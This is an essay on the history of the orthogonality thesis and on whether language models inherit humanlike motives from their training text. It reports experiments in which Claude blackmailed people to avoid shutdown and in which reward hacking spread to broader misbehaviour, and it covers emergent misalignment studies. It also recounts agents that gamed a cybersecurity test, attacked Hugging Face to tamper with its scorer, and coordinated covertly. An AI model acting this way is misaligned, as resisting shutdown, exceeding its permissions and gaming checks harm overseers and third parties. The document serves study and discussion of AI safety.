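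The computer's flaw is very human, but it doesn't come from the computer's intelligence. Another trainer would presumably have produced a machine that landed safely. So "Ananke" is consistent with Lem's note on Golem, where he says only that a brain *can* be separated from a personality. The story also shows that a machine can acquire a human trait without anyone intending it, which matters for machines trained on human writing. But the ship's computer still appears to be trying to land safely, though compulsively, so Cornelius may have given it a bad habit rather than a new goal.

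In "The Mask" (1974), Lem considers whether a machine could know if it had escaped its original purpose. Its narrator first appears as a beautiful woman at a royal court, then emerges from that body as a huge metal insect, which the king has sent to hunt down one of his enemies. She becomes less and less sure that she wants to harm the man but, as Barnouw points out, she can't convince herself that these doubts are more than part of her program. The doubts could be useful to the hunt, since a hunter that thinks in complicated and unpredictable ways might be better at catching clever prey.

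A machine, including Golem, might sincerely believe that it chose its own aims when that belief is really part of how it pursues the aims its makers gave it. Lem doesn't settle whether this has happened in "The Mask", because the machine fails to act at the crucial moment. Her feelings for the man are human, so she isn't an example of a mind with a strange goal.

### What Lem argued outside fiction

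Lem's most direct statements about machine minds are in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a book about the future of technology. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) quotes several of them, including his prediction that there will be no artificial people and no revolt of thinking machines against humanity. Lem says all such myths have "a common anthropomorphic denominator", because the people who tell them reduce a machine's thinking to a human pattern. He expects machines to bring surprises and dangers that nobody can yet imagine.

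Yudkowsky made the same criticism of robot stories in 2006, more than forty years later. Lem also applies it to machines in general rather than to one character. Few English-speaking readers could have known the passage, since the first complete English translation of the book appeared in 2014.

However, Lem expects no artificial people because nobody will need them. He thinks an exact electronic copy of a living brain will certainly be possible, "but no one is going to do it." Brown compares this with alchemy, since physicists know how to turn mercury into gold but nobody bothers. Lem is predicting what people will choose to build, while the orthogonality thesis is about what they could build. On the latter, he says here only that a machine could be just like a person.

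In another passage, Lem comes closer to describing a large space of possible minds. He suggests that humans are rather ordinary intelligent beings, because evolution selected for relatively few characteristics in them. He thinks more intelligent beings could exist, and that there may be other routes to the states nature has reached. This resembles Yudkowsky's map, on which all of humanity fits into a tiny circle. But Lem is discussing how intelligence might arise and how far it might go, and he doesn't say that two equally intelligent minds could want completely different things.

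In his essay "Robots in Science Fiction" (1970), however, Lem objects to Asimov's Laws of Robotics because he thinks they give a false picture of what is possible. He argues that an intelligent being must be able to change its own program to suit goals it sets for itself, so engineers couldn't make a truly intelligent robot that was permanently bound to be good. Golem, whose builders try to bind it in this way, could have illustrated the essay.

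Lem infers too quickly that a machine will do something because it can. Gandhi could swallow the pill that would make him want to kill people, but he has no reason to. Likewise, a robot that cared only about protecting people could be able to delete the First Law and still never do it, because people would be less safe afterwards. Lem would be right about a robot that obeyed the Law unwillingly, but he doesn't show that every robot with a built-in goal must be like that.

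Lem therefore states one half of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't require a human personality. He makes this general point clearly and in his own name, decades before Bostrom. But he never claims the other half, that intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and he tends to reject it. Someone could agree with everything he says about human motives and still expect every sufficiently intelligent machine to give up the task it was built for and take up philosophy, as happens in *Golem XIV*.

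## How technical writers came to state the thesis

If neither Lem nor the earlier storytellers stated the orthogonality thesis, the most likely candidates are the mathematicians, psychologists and computer scientists who began writing about machines' goals around 1959. They had a practical reason to do so, because a useful machine needs a goal and somebody has to choose it.

### Good and Wiener

In June 1959, the British statistician I. J. Good prepared a research lecture for IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He expected people to use a good enough machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress to follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings."

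This advice would be unnecessary if intelligence made machines kind, so Good must have thought that a machine far cleverer than its designers could have an aim other than kindness. But he doesn't say what other aims are possible, or whether an aim would survive as each machine designed the next.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured on a similar subject in Chicago that December. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacks the assumption that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence is a program that plays checkers. It scores each possible move by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would best have separated past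 wins from losses, and adopts those. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer.

Wiener concludes that the makers of such machines cannot fully control them. His example also shows, on a very small scale, how ability can grow while a goal stays the same. The program's method of evaluating positions changes, but its goal is still to win.

Wiener's main worry is a machine with a purpose that only resembles what people want. A computer trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compares such machines to the magic in fables, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives the money from a factory as compensation after his son is killed in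 its machinery. Wiener advises people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The bottle factory resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine, but it isn't highly intelligent. Its owner loses his money because he notices the problem too late, not because the factory outwits him. Wiener also expects the human brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thought for a long time.

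Another passage seems to contradict the thesis but is consistent with it. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener writes, and he imagines clever Greek slaves dominating their less intelligent Roman masters. He thinks people will find it harder to stay in charge of machines as the machines improve. But a Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence helped him get his way, whereas a machine might have no wishes except the ones its builders gave it. Wiener's example therefore shows intelligence serving goals that a mind already has, as the orthogonality thesis would predict.

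### Neisser and Simon on single-minded programs

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that people who expect machines to think like humans misunderstand human thought. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quotes his three reasons: human thinking is part of a person's growth, it never entirely loses its connection with emotion, and it almost always serves "a multiplicity of motives at the same time". Neisser found none of these features in any existing or planned program.

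Neisser criticized anthropomorphism more than forty years before Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter. But he presented the lack of human motives as a difference between machine and human thought, and didn't claim that a machine without those motives could be just as capable. Someone could accept all three of his points and still conclude, as Heylighen does, that a machine with a single goal would never cope with the real world.

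Herbert Simon's reply comes closer to the thesis. He agrees that most programs seem to have one top-level goal, but he describes two ways of giving them more. A program can queue its goals, or it can test each option against several criteria at once. A hungry gentleman, for example, wants roast beef that he obtained legally, and he wants to eat it with a knife and fork while wearing his dinner jacket. Simon sees no need to call any one of these criteria "the goal". Chess programs already used several criteria, such as protecting pieces and controlling the centre. He thinks programs were single-minded mainly because programmers had oversimplified the criteria, since the same mechanisms could handle many more.

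Simon also thinks emotion serves a practical purpose by interrupting an organism when it needs to drop what it is doing, such as when it hears a loud noise or runs short of food. By this reasoning, a paperclip machine would need something like alarm to respond to a fire in the factory, but it would not need resentment.

Simon treats motives as something a designer can add or leave out. But he says his paper is only about human behaviour, and he doesn't ask what a mind much more intelligent than a human could want.

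### Good and Minsky on machines beyond control

By 1970 Good was worrying about machines that people couldn't switch off. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a passage in which Good imagines a machine that recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid and chooses older men who don't fear losing their jobs. Later the machine replaces the operators with robots and has its opponents ridiculed or imprisoned. Good concludes that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

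Good never says what goal his machine has. Its scheme would help with almost any goal, so he comes close to describing instrumental convergence, but he doesn't explain why machines with different goals would all resist being switched off.

Muehlhauser also credits Good with the possibility of "pointless" optimization by a superintelligence, but Good is writing about consciousness, not about goals like the paperclip machine's. If machines that couldn't be conscious replaced people, he says, their society might be complex and interesting, but no one would exist to find it interesting. He gives this "zombie world" a value of zero, and considers it better than many human societies in which most people have lived in misery. His zombies could have any goals, including human ones.

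In 1982 Good suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of designing an ethical one. So he thought a machine could be highly intelligent before anyone had worked out how to make one ethical. The plan depends on the machine's motivation, because a machine with a goal other than solving those problems might give whatever answer served that goal.

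Marvin Minsky discusses both fiction and machine goals in his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), which he later revised considerably for the web. He expects programmers to stop writing detailed instructions and tell computers what they want instead. He thinks this is risky because the more freedom a servant has to choose the means, the more ways it can go wrong. People also can't fully explain their goals, because those goals are ambiguous.

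Minsky is most worried about programs that make themselves more powerful. He writes that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples are Williamson's humanoids and the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which decides to save humanity from an unsuspected enemy at any cost.

This is a general warning about very intelligent machines, but it is narrower than the orthogonality thesis because Minsky says only that a machine's goals might conflict with human ones, not that they could be almost anything. The machines he cites mostly have recognizable motives, and one of them, the Mailman in *True Names*, develops new ambitions as it evolves. He comes closer to the thesis when he says that people ultimately use knowledge to gain "whichever ends we seek". Hume could have agreed with that, but Minsky doesn't apply it to every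 possible mind.

### From *Creating Friendly AI* to the name

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a book-length proposal for building a machine that wants to help people and keeps wanting to as it improves itself. He argues that selfishness and resentment are products of evolution, so a machine won't develop them just by becoming intelligent. His argument is a general reply to the stories about vengeful computers, and it concerns machines much more intelligent than people.

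But the machine he wants to build has a humane goal, and the book is mainly about how to give a machine that goal and preserve it. The book therefore has the most trouble meeting the precursor test's requirement of a goal foreign to human motives. A reader could piece together a version of the thesis from its discussions of how such a project might fail, and could reasonably date the thesis to 2001. Bostrom's paperclip passage, published two years later, is the earliest of these texts to meet all four conditions clearly.

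In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any advanced AI would tend to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies, which he called "basic drives". His opening example is a chess-playing robot. The argument assumes that machines can have many different goals, since shared drives would be unremarkable if all machines had the same goal. Omohundro therefore relies on something like the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't set out to defend it.

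Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers on the subject "pioneering" but objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that a machine feels and might resist. The philosopher Carissa Véliz repeats the objection in *Moral zombies* (2021). She adds that a program's goals don't allow it to change course after reflecting on the meaning of life. She thinks it would have to feel the pull of reasons to do that.

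In the 2012 paper that named the thesis, Bostrom says that a superintelligence won't necessarily have any of the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others, spiritual contemplation and a taste for refined culture. The first of these, curiosity, is the one humanlike trait of Lem's Golem.

| Text | Highly intelligent? | Goal foreign to human motives? | Goal unchanged as intelligence grows? | Claim about minds in general? |
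|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 and 1970 | Yes | Not specified | Not discussed | Only that a machine's aims matter |
| Wiener, 1960 | Doubtful | Yes, making bottles | Only in a checkers program | Only about badly stated purposes |
| Neisser, 1963 | No | Not specified | Not discussed | Only that programs lack human motives |
| Minsky, 1984 | Yes | Mostly no | Not in the case of the Mailman | Only that goals may conflict with ours |
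| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Yes | Not the main example | Yes, if the design works | Yes, that human motives need not come with intelligence |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Yes | Yes, making paperclips | Yes | Yes |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Yes | Not in the chess example | Yes | Assumed |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Yes | Yes, counting sand | Yes | Yes |

### What Muehlhauser's timeline leaves out

Muehlhauser's timeline has thirteen dated entries, from the novelist Samuel Butler's warning in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world, to Vernor Vinge's argument in 1993 that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. Four entries begin with fiction. Muehlhauser credits *R.U.R.* with the idea that robots could destroy humanity, and Williamson's "With Folded Hands" with the idea that a simple rule can leave out much of what people value. He credits *Colossus* with the idea of an arms race for superintelligent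 computers, and *The Adolescence of P-1* with the idea that a machine would seek survival and resources as instrumental goals.

None of the thirteen entries is about the independence of intelligence and goals. Muehlhauser knew of the idea when he compiled the list, because he refers readers to Bostrom's 2012 paper in his entry on *P-1*, and Bostrom thanks him in that paper for comments. He may have searched for an early statement of the idea and found none, which might suggest that nobody had stated it by 1993. But he may also have thought it too obvious to list, or counted it as part of another idea.

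Muehlhauser calls the timeline incomplete, and some of its gaps are large. It omits Lem, perhaps because *Summa Technologiae* had not yet appeared in a complete English translation. It also omits Wiener's 1960 article, although that was published in English, in *Science*, and concerned the goals people give to machines. A search that missed Wiener could easily have missed a clear statement of the thesis by someone less famous. The lack of an early statement in the timeline is therefore only weak evidence that the idea came late.

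Good, Wiener, Neisser, Simon and Minsky all wrote about machines and motives, but none of them stated the thesis in general form, perhaps because they had other questions to answer. Good, Wiener and Minsky wanted people to keep control of powerful machines, while Neisser and Simon wanted to understand human thought. The thesis is most useful as a reply to someone who expects a superintelligence to become good by itself, and few people defended that view in detail before the 1990s.

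In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that as a young man he had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it. His later arguments for the orthogonality thesis are partly arguments against that view.

The years between the end of the timeline and Bostrom's 2003 paper are also poorly documented. Muehlhauser writes that many ideas later developed by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first came up on the extropians mailing list, a forum for discussing future technology that began in 1991. Its members had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser thought the agreement covered all messages before 1998, but the programmer Wei Dai pointed out in a comment under the timeline that the public archive included messages from 1996 and 1997. The earliest clear published statement of the thesis among these texts dates from 2003, but somebody may have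 stated it on the list several years earlier.

### Precedence and influence

A work has precedence if it contained the idea first. It influenced a later work only if the later writer drew on it, directly or through someone else. Dates are enough to establish precedence, but showing influence requires further evidence, such as a citation or the writer's own recollection.

Muehlhauser's timeline mostly shows who had an idea first. He describes Ryan's novel in the vocabulary of a paper that Bostrom published 35 years later. This gives the novel slightly too much credit, because P-1's programmer gave it the drive to survive, so that goal isn't instrumental. Muehlhauser also gives no evidence that Bostrom had read the novel. Similarly, a writer on the website LessWrong was "struck by the strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the site's discussions of AI (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral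 and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). People are usually struck by a similarity they hadn't known about, so this suggests that the site's members had reached at least some of Wiener's conclusions without his help.

Muehlhauser values the history partly because it can help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently. He gave this reason when Wei Dai asked whether the timeline had been worth the effort.

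Several technical writers drew on stories. Wiener retold three fables about magic. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good treated this very human motive only as an obstacle, which he thought a machine could avoid by gradually improving itself instead.

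Minsky's afterword is the most direct evidence of influence, because he cites Williamson, Jones, Clarke and Vinge as examples of what could go wrong. But an afterword to a novel is likely to mention novels, so this doesn't show that he got the idea from them. He could also adapt a story to fit his argument. He writes that Hal decides people can't properly appreciate the mission, whereas in Clarke's novel, Hal's behavior results from the order to keep the mission secret.

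According to the historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, Vinge's novella "inspired a generation of computer scientists" to think about life online in new ways. That influence was on how people imagined computer networks, not on what they believed about the goals of intelligent machines.

Wiener, Good and Minsky took examples from fiction, but it is harder to show that they took the argument from it. Wiener's reasoning would work without the fables, since it depends on the speed of machines and on how badly people communicate what they want.

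Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who stated the thesis, use fiction mainly to illustrate mistakes. The only fiction Bostrom discusses in his 2012 paper is the pulp magazine covers with lustful aliens, an example he takes from Yudkowsky. He draws mostly on philosophers and AI researchers, including Hume, Parfit, Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has admitted to treating fiction as evidence, so stories may well have shaped his thinking in ways he didn't notice. But the paperclip machine's resemblance to Dick's factories or Williamson's humanoids isn't enough to show that the idea came from them.

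Wiener's remark about subservience is very close to what the witness in *Golem XIV* says about the humblest slave, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Lem borrowed the thought. He may have, since he knew Wiener's work on cybernetics. He may also have reached it himself, since people have been writing about servants cleverer than their masters since ancient times.

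## Humanlike motives in machines trained on human writing

In the 2012 paper that named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom wrote that if engineers copied a person's brain into software in enough detail, the copy might well have humanlike motives. It might want what the person had wanted, and might keep some of those wants even after the engineers made it superintelligent. But he cautioned that copying the brain, or later running or improving the copy, could corrupt the person's values.

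Nobody has copied a human brain in this way, but the language models behind today's chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels and film plots. If that is a kind of copying, the models may have humanlike motives. Readers who expected computers to be lonely or resentful could then be right, though for a reason few storytellers gave.

### How learning from text resembles copying a brain

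Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts it to make its predictions more accurate. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant, for example by showing it good answers or rewarding it for solving problems.

A copy of one person's brain would have that person's motives, whereas pretraining uses text by millions of people who wanted different things. To predict how a jealous husband's letter continues, a model must have learned what jealous people write, but it doesn't have to be jealous. Bostrom's sand-counting machine could likewise learn about love without feeling it.

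However, the sand-counting machine's knowledge of love never determines what it does, whereas a language model's predictions become its own words. If a model predicts that an AI in its position would resist being shut down, and software carries out whatever the model writes, it will resist. Whether it "really" wants to survive matters less than whether it resists consistently, since the same model can write a jealous letter in one conversation and a generous one in the next.

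Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe language models as "actors or authors capable of simulating a vast repertoire of characters". The characters come from the training text, and some of them are fictional. The assistant that people talk to is another character. On this view, post-training helps select that character, but it may also give the assistant traits nobody chose, much as the ship's computer in Lem's "Ananke" acquired its trainer's compulsiveness.

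### Amodei on inherited motives

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that models inherit motives from people. He wrote that pretraining gives them "a vast range of humanlike motivations", or personas. He thinks post-training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal.

Amodei was arguing against people who think advanced AI will inevitably seek power. They reason that a model trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek it everywhere. He replies that this assumes a machine with one narrow goal, and that his company's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complicated.

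This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip machine could be possible even if every company built something humanlike instead, and Amodei traces the humanlike motives to the training text, not to the models' intelligence. But it counts against Bostrom's expectation that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. Developers had a vast supply of human writing to train models on, which made human ways of talking and behaving relatively easy to reproduce.

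Amodei doesn't find this inheritance reassuring. Models read many stories in which AIs rebel, and these might lead them to expect that they will rebel too. A model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might even be power-hungry by temperament, like people who enjoy being "evil masterminds" more than they enjoy whatever they are plotting to get. If he is right, a machine could behave like the robots in *R.U.R.* partly because it had read *R.U.R.*

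Anthropic tries to use the same process for good by training Claude on a long document, which it calls a constitution, that describes the character it wants Claude to have. Amodei compares this to a child imitating the virtues of fictional role models.

He describes several of Anthropic's experiments as evidence that personas matter, but gives no numbers. In one, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. Instrumental convergence could explain this just as well as a persona, since a model with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on.

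Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and afterwards misbehaved in unrelated ways, as if it had decided that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by instead asking Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the tasks.

The cheating was much the same whether it was forbidden or permitted, so a machine that cared only about its reward would have no obvious reason to become destructive only after the forbidden kind. A machine playing a character would have a reason, because breaking a rule is stronger evidence of someone's character than following an odd request. Amodei says his researchers are still working on ways to test this explanation.

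### Whether humanlike motives would last

In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has misdescribed his opponents, who don't need to assume a single-minded machine because power helps with a complicated set of goals as much as with a single one. Mowshowitz also thinks that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations and should fall away as a machine overcomes them, as he thinks it does in people who become very good at something. But expertise mainly changes how people do the thing they are good at. For example, a chess grandmaster may love her children as much as a beginner does, even though she plays with fewer quirks.

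A commenter under that post quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of things a machine wants makes no difference. Suppose a machine wants friends, music and paperclips. A thousand units of resources satisfy its wish for friends, and a million satisfy its wish for music, but it always wants more paperclips. If it controlled a billion units, it would use 99.9% of them for paperclips, and from the outside it would look much like a machine that wanted only paperclips.

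Yudkowsky's reply works for wants that a machine satisfies by using up resources. Humanlike motives also include an unwillingness to do certain things, such as hurting people to get more music. A machine that was unwilling to hurt people would not do so to make paperclips, however many it wanted, unless that unwillingness weakened as the machine became more capable.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a reason to think it would weaken. He doesn't name Amodei, but the same commenter recommends Byrnes's essay as a better response to Amodei's observations, and Byrnes does take them more seriously. He accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless. But he thinks there are only two ways, in practice, for any machine to find actions that achieve something difficult.

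A machine can choose its actions by imitation or by search. A language model imitates people by predicting what a skilled person would do and doing that. It isn't ruthless, because most people aren't. A machine that searches looks for whatever actions will bring about a given result. Byrnes thinks search makes a machine ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. For example, a rule not to lie becomes a rule not to "get caught lying", because only the lies that somebody catches affect the machine's score.

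He then argues that imitation can't produce a superintelligence. In an exchange under the essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences. The models would have needed some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. If they kept what worked, they would be selecting ideas by search, and the original human text would influence them less with each century. This argument, like the one that competition would reshape machines' goals, depends on what survives a long process of selection.

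The commenter Byrnes was answering pointed out that humanity has already been in such a box. People invented writing and science without outside help, by pursuing what they wanted, and their social instincts kept them from all becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might have picked up something like those instincts. Byrnes replies that he thinks today's models capture deep knowledge but have no equivalent of the open-ended way people keep learning over long periods. He thinks a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during the month.

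Much therefore depends on where models get their abilities. Byrnes attributes almost all of them to imitation, but the commenter notes that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scores well. Byrnes's argument would look weaker if a model stayed considerate through a lot of this training. If the model became ruthless instead, his worry would apply sooner than he expects.

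Byrnes's prediction is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could pursue almost any goal ruthlessly. He says he would in principle be happy for a ruthless machine to rule the universe if it created a wonderful future for everyone, but he thinks attempting this would be extremely dangerous.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, or "flag". Investigators could read the motives the agents gave in their reasoning.

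METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff members wrote with a contractor from Redwood Research. According to the report, one agent set up an unauthorized message board after concluding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Within hours, agents on the board worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the answers without breaking into anything. About 1,200 agents used the board during the week, and about 700 joined the attack.

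The agents' attack on another company is puzzling if they could already produce the answers. Greenblatt explains that they had read a paper about the test and mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would fail anyone who had clearly cheated. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and shared infrastructure. OpenAI's first account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was simply that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

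The agents were more like Clarke's Hal than the robots in *R.U.R.* Hal kills without resentment, because the crew has become an obstacle. Nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that the agents resented anyone, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

The agents were also hardly wise, though a few showed restraint. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another, which had uploaded a harmful file to Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to manipulate people into helping. A single OpenAI model was responsible for roughly 95% of the activity, so agents with the same abilities probably made different choices about whether to join. Something other than intelligence, perhaps chance or what each agent had just read, must explain the difference.

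The loving machine has a closer counterpart, although the agents were loyal to one another. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." They recruited agents to end their runs early and submit an answer, which would trigger a message to the board with information about the scorer.

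The agents may have sacrificed little. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets or had already seen a flag by cheating, and so expected to fail anyway. Suppose such an agent had a 1% chance of passing, and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.01 expected passes, and the others would gain 3. But an agent that cared only about its own result would still refuse.

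At least some agents seem to have cared about more than their own scores. They may have learned this from human writing, which is full of people who die for their comrades. They may also have treated other copies of the same model as extensions of themselves, or OpenAI's training may have encouraged teamwork in some other way. The agents' words alone can't show whether they were loyal, because a model that learned to reason from human writing might use the language of loyalty even when loyalty played no part in its reasoning.

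The same problem arises with their apparent emotions. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, a reader listed exclamations such as "OH MY GOD!" from the agents' reasoning and asked how typical they were. Someone who appears to have worked on the investigation answered that excitement seemed common but that the team hadn't studied emotional language systematically. The reader also saw parallels with "The Terrarium", a LessWrong story in which agents use emotional language to press others into sacrificing themselves. Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), remarks that readers would have dismissed the incident as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as a story. The agents' model might have learned from stories like "The Terrarium", or the story's writer might just have predicted well.

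Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say where the agents' motives came from. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the question, and the investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" drive such incidents and how training produced them. Tracing motives to training would take experiments that vary the training, and researchers have run a few on other models.

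### Intelligence or training data

Suppose a language model acts as if it resents its owner. Its intelligence might have produced the resentment, just as Heinlein's computer became lonely once it had enough connections. Or the model might have learned resentment from characters in its training text. Only the first explanation would support the view that human motives come with intelligence.

One way to test whether a humanlike motive comes from a model's intelligence or its training is to compare models of different sizes that learned from the same text. If intelligence produces the motive, the motive should appear or grow stronger in the larger models. Another way is to compare equally capable models that were trained differently, which should differ in the motive if training produces it.

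For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that recommended enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The additional training had no such effect when the examples instead showed people asking for insecure code for a computer security class.

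A few thousand bad examples can hardly have made GPT-4o more intelligent, so its new hostility must have come from the training. In the security class result, as in Anthropic's experiment with permitted cheating, similar behaviour had a different effect when there was an innocent reason for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers have found the same kind of spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour in more realistic training.

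Mantas Mazeika and colleagues compared models of differing ability in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for its choices. More capable models chose more consistently. Their preferences were also more alike, which might suggest that intelligence leads minds towards the same goals.

But defenders of the thesis would expect a capable agent to be consistent whatever its goal, and the similarity between models has a simpler explanation. Developers train models on much of the same internet text and then make them into similar kinds of assistant. A more capable model may absorb more of what that text has in common. To attribute the similarity to intelligence, researchers would have to show that capable models agree even when they learn from very different text.

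Tice and colleagues varied the training text in the most direct test so far of whether stories about hostile AI make AI hostile. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent nonhumans such as Hal. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial news articles, science fiction passages, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in one model's artificial documents and well in the other's.

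The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned action was always tempting because it would help with many different goals, as instrumental convergence describes. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

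| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Hostile AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the first two models is the most useful for separating the effects of intelligence and training data. After post-training, they averaged 49% and 48% on seven tests of ability. Yet before post-training, the model trained on ordinary writing about AI chose the misaligned action much more often. Since the models were about equally capable, their training text can explain this difference but their intelligence can't.

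The 51% is weaker evidence that hostile stories do harm than it may seem, because a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on the most text about hostile AI was therefore close to guessing. The extra documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. Stories about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the documents didn't cover, so fiction may also be a way to counter the harm done by hostile stories. Some of the experiments used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI that a group called Hyperstition had curated.

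After post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on extra stories about hostile AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added material about hostile AI only near the end of pretraining, some of its harmful effect survived post-training.

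These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and choosing a misaligned action is different from carrying it out. The experiment also concerned what models expect an AI to do, not whether they acquire love or resentment from human writing in general. That would be hard to test because so much human writing is about what people want. Reinforcement learning agents trained without such text offer a rough comparison. According to Byrnes, people who worked with these agents before language models became dominant found them ruthless by default. He doesn't mention any that were lonely, but those agents could do far fewer things than a language model can.

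None of these studies varied model size and training text together. Comparing sizes alone isn't enough, because a larger model also learns more from its text. If resentment grew with size, the cause might be the larger model's greater intelligence, or it might be that the model had learned more from resentful characters in its text. To separate the two, researchers would need at least four models, a small and a large one trained on stories about kind machines, and another such pair trained on stories about hostile ones. A novelist illustrating the thesis would need the same arrangement, with two dull machines and two brilliant ones. The experiment would take a lot of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

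If both large models turned out kinder than the small ones, regardless of their training text, that would give Socrates some experimental support. If both turned out more resentful, that would give some support to the writers of robot revolts. But if each large model resembled the machines in its training text more closely than its small counterpart did, greater intelligence would only be making the models better at learning whatever motives the text contained. The one hint so far favours this last result. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that pretraining has more influence on larger models, though they haven't yet tested this with stories about AI.
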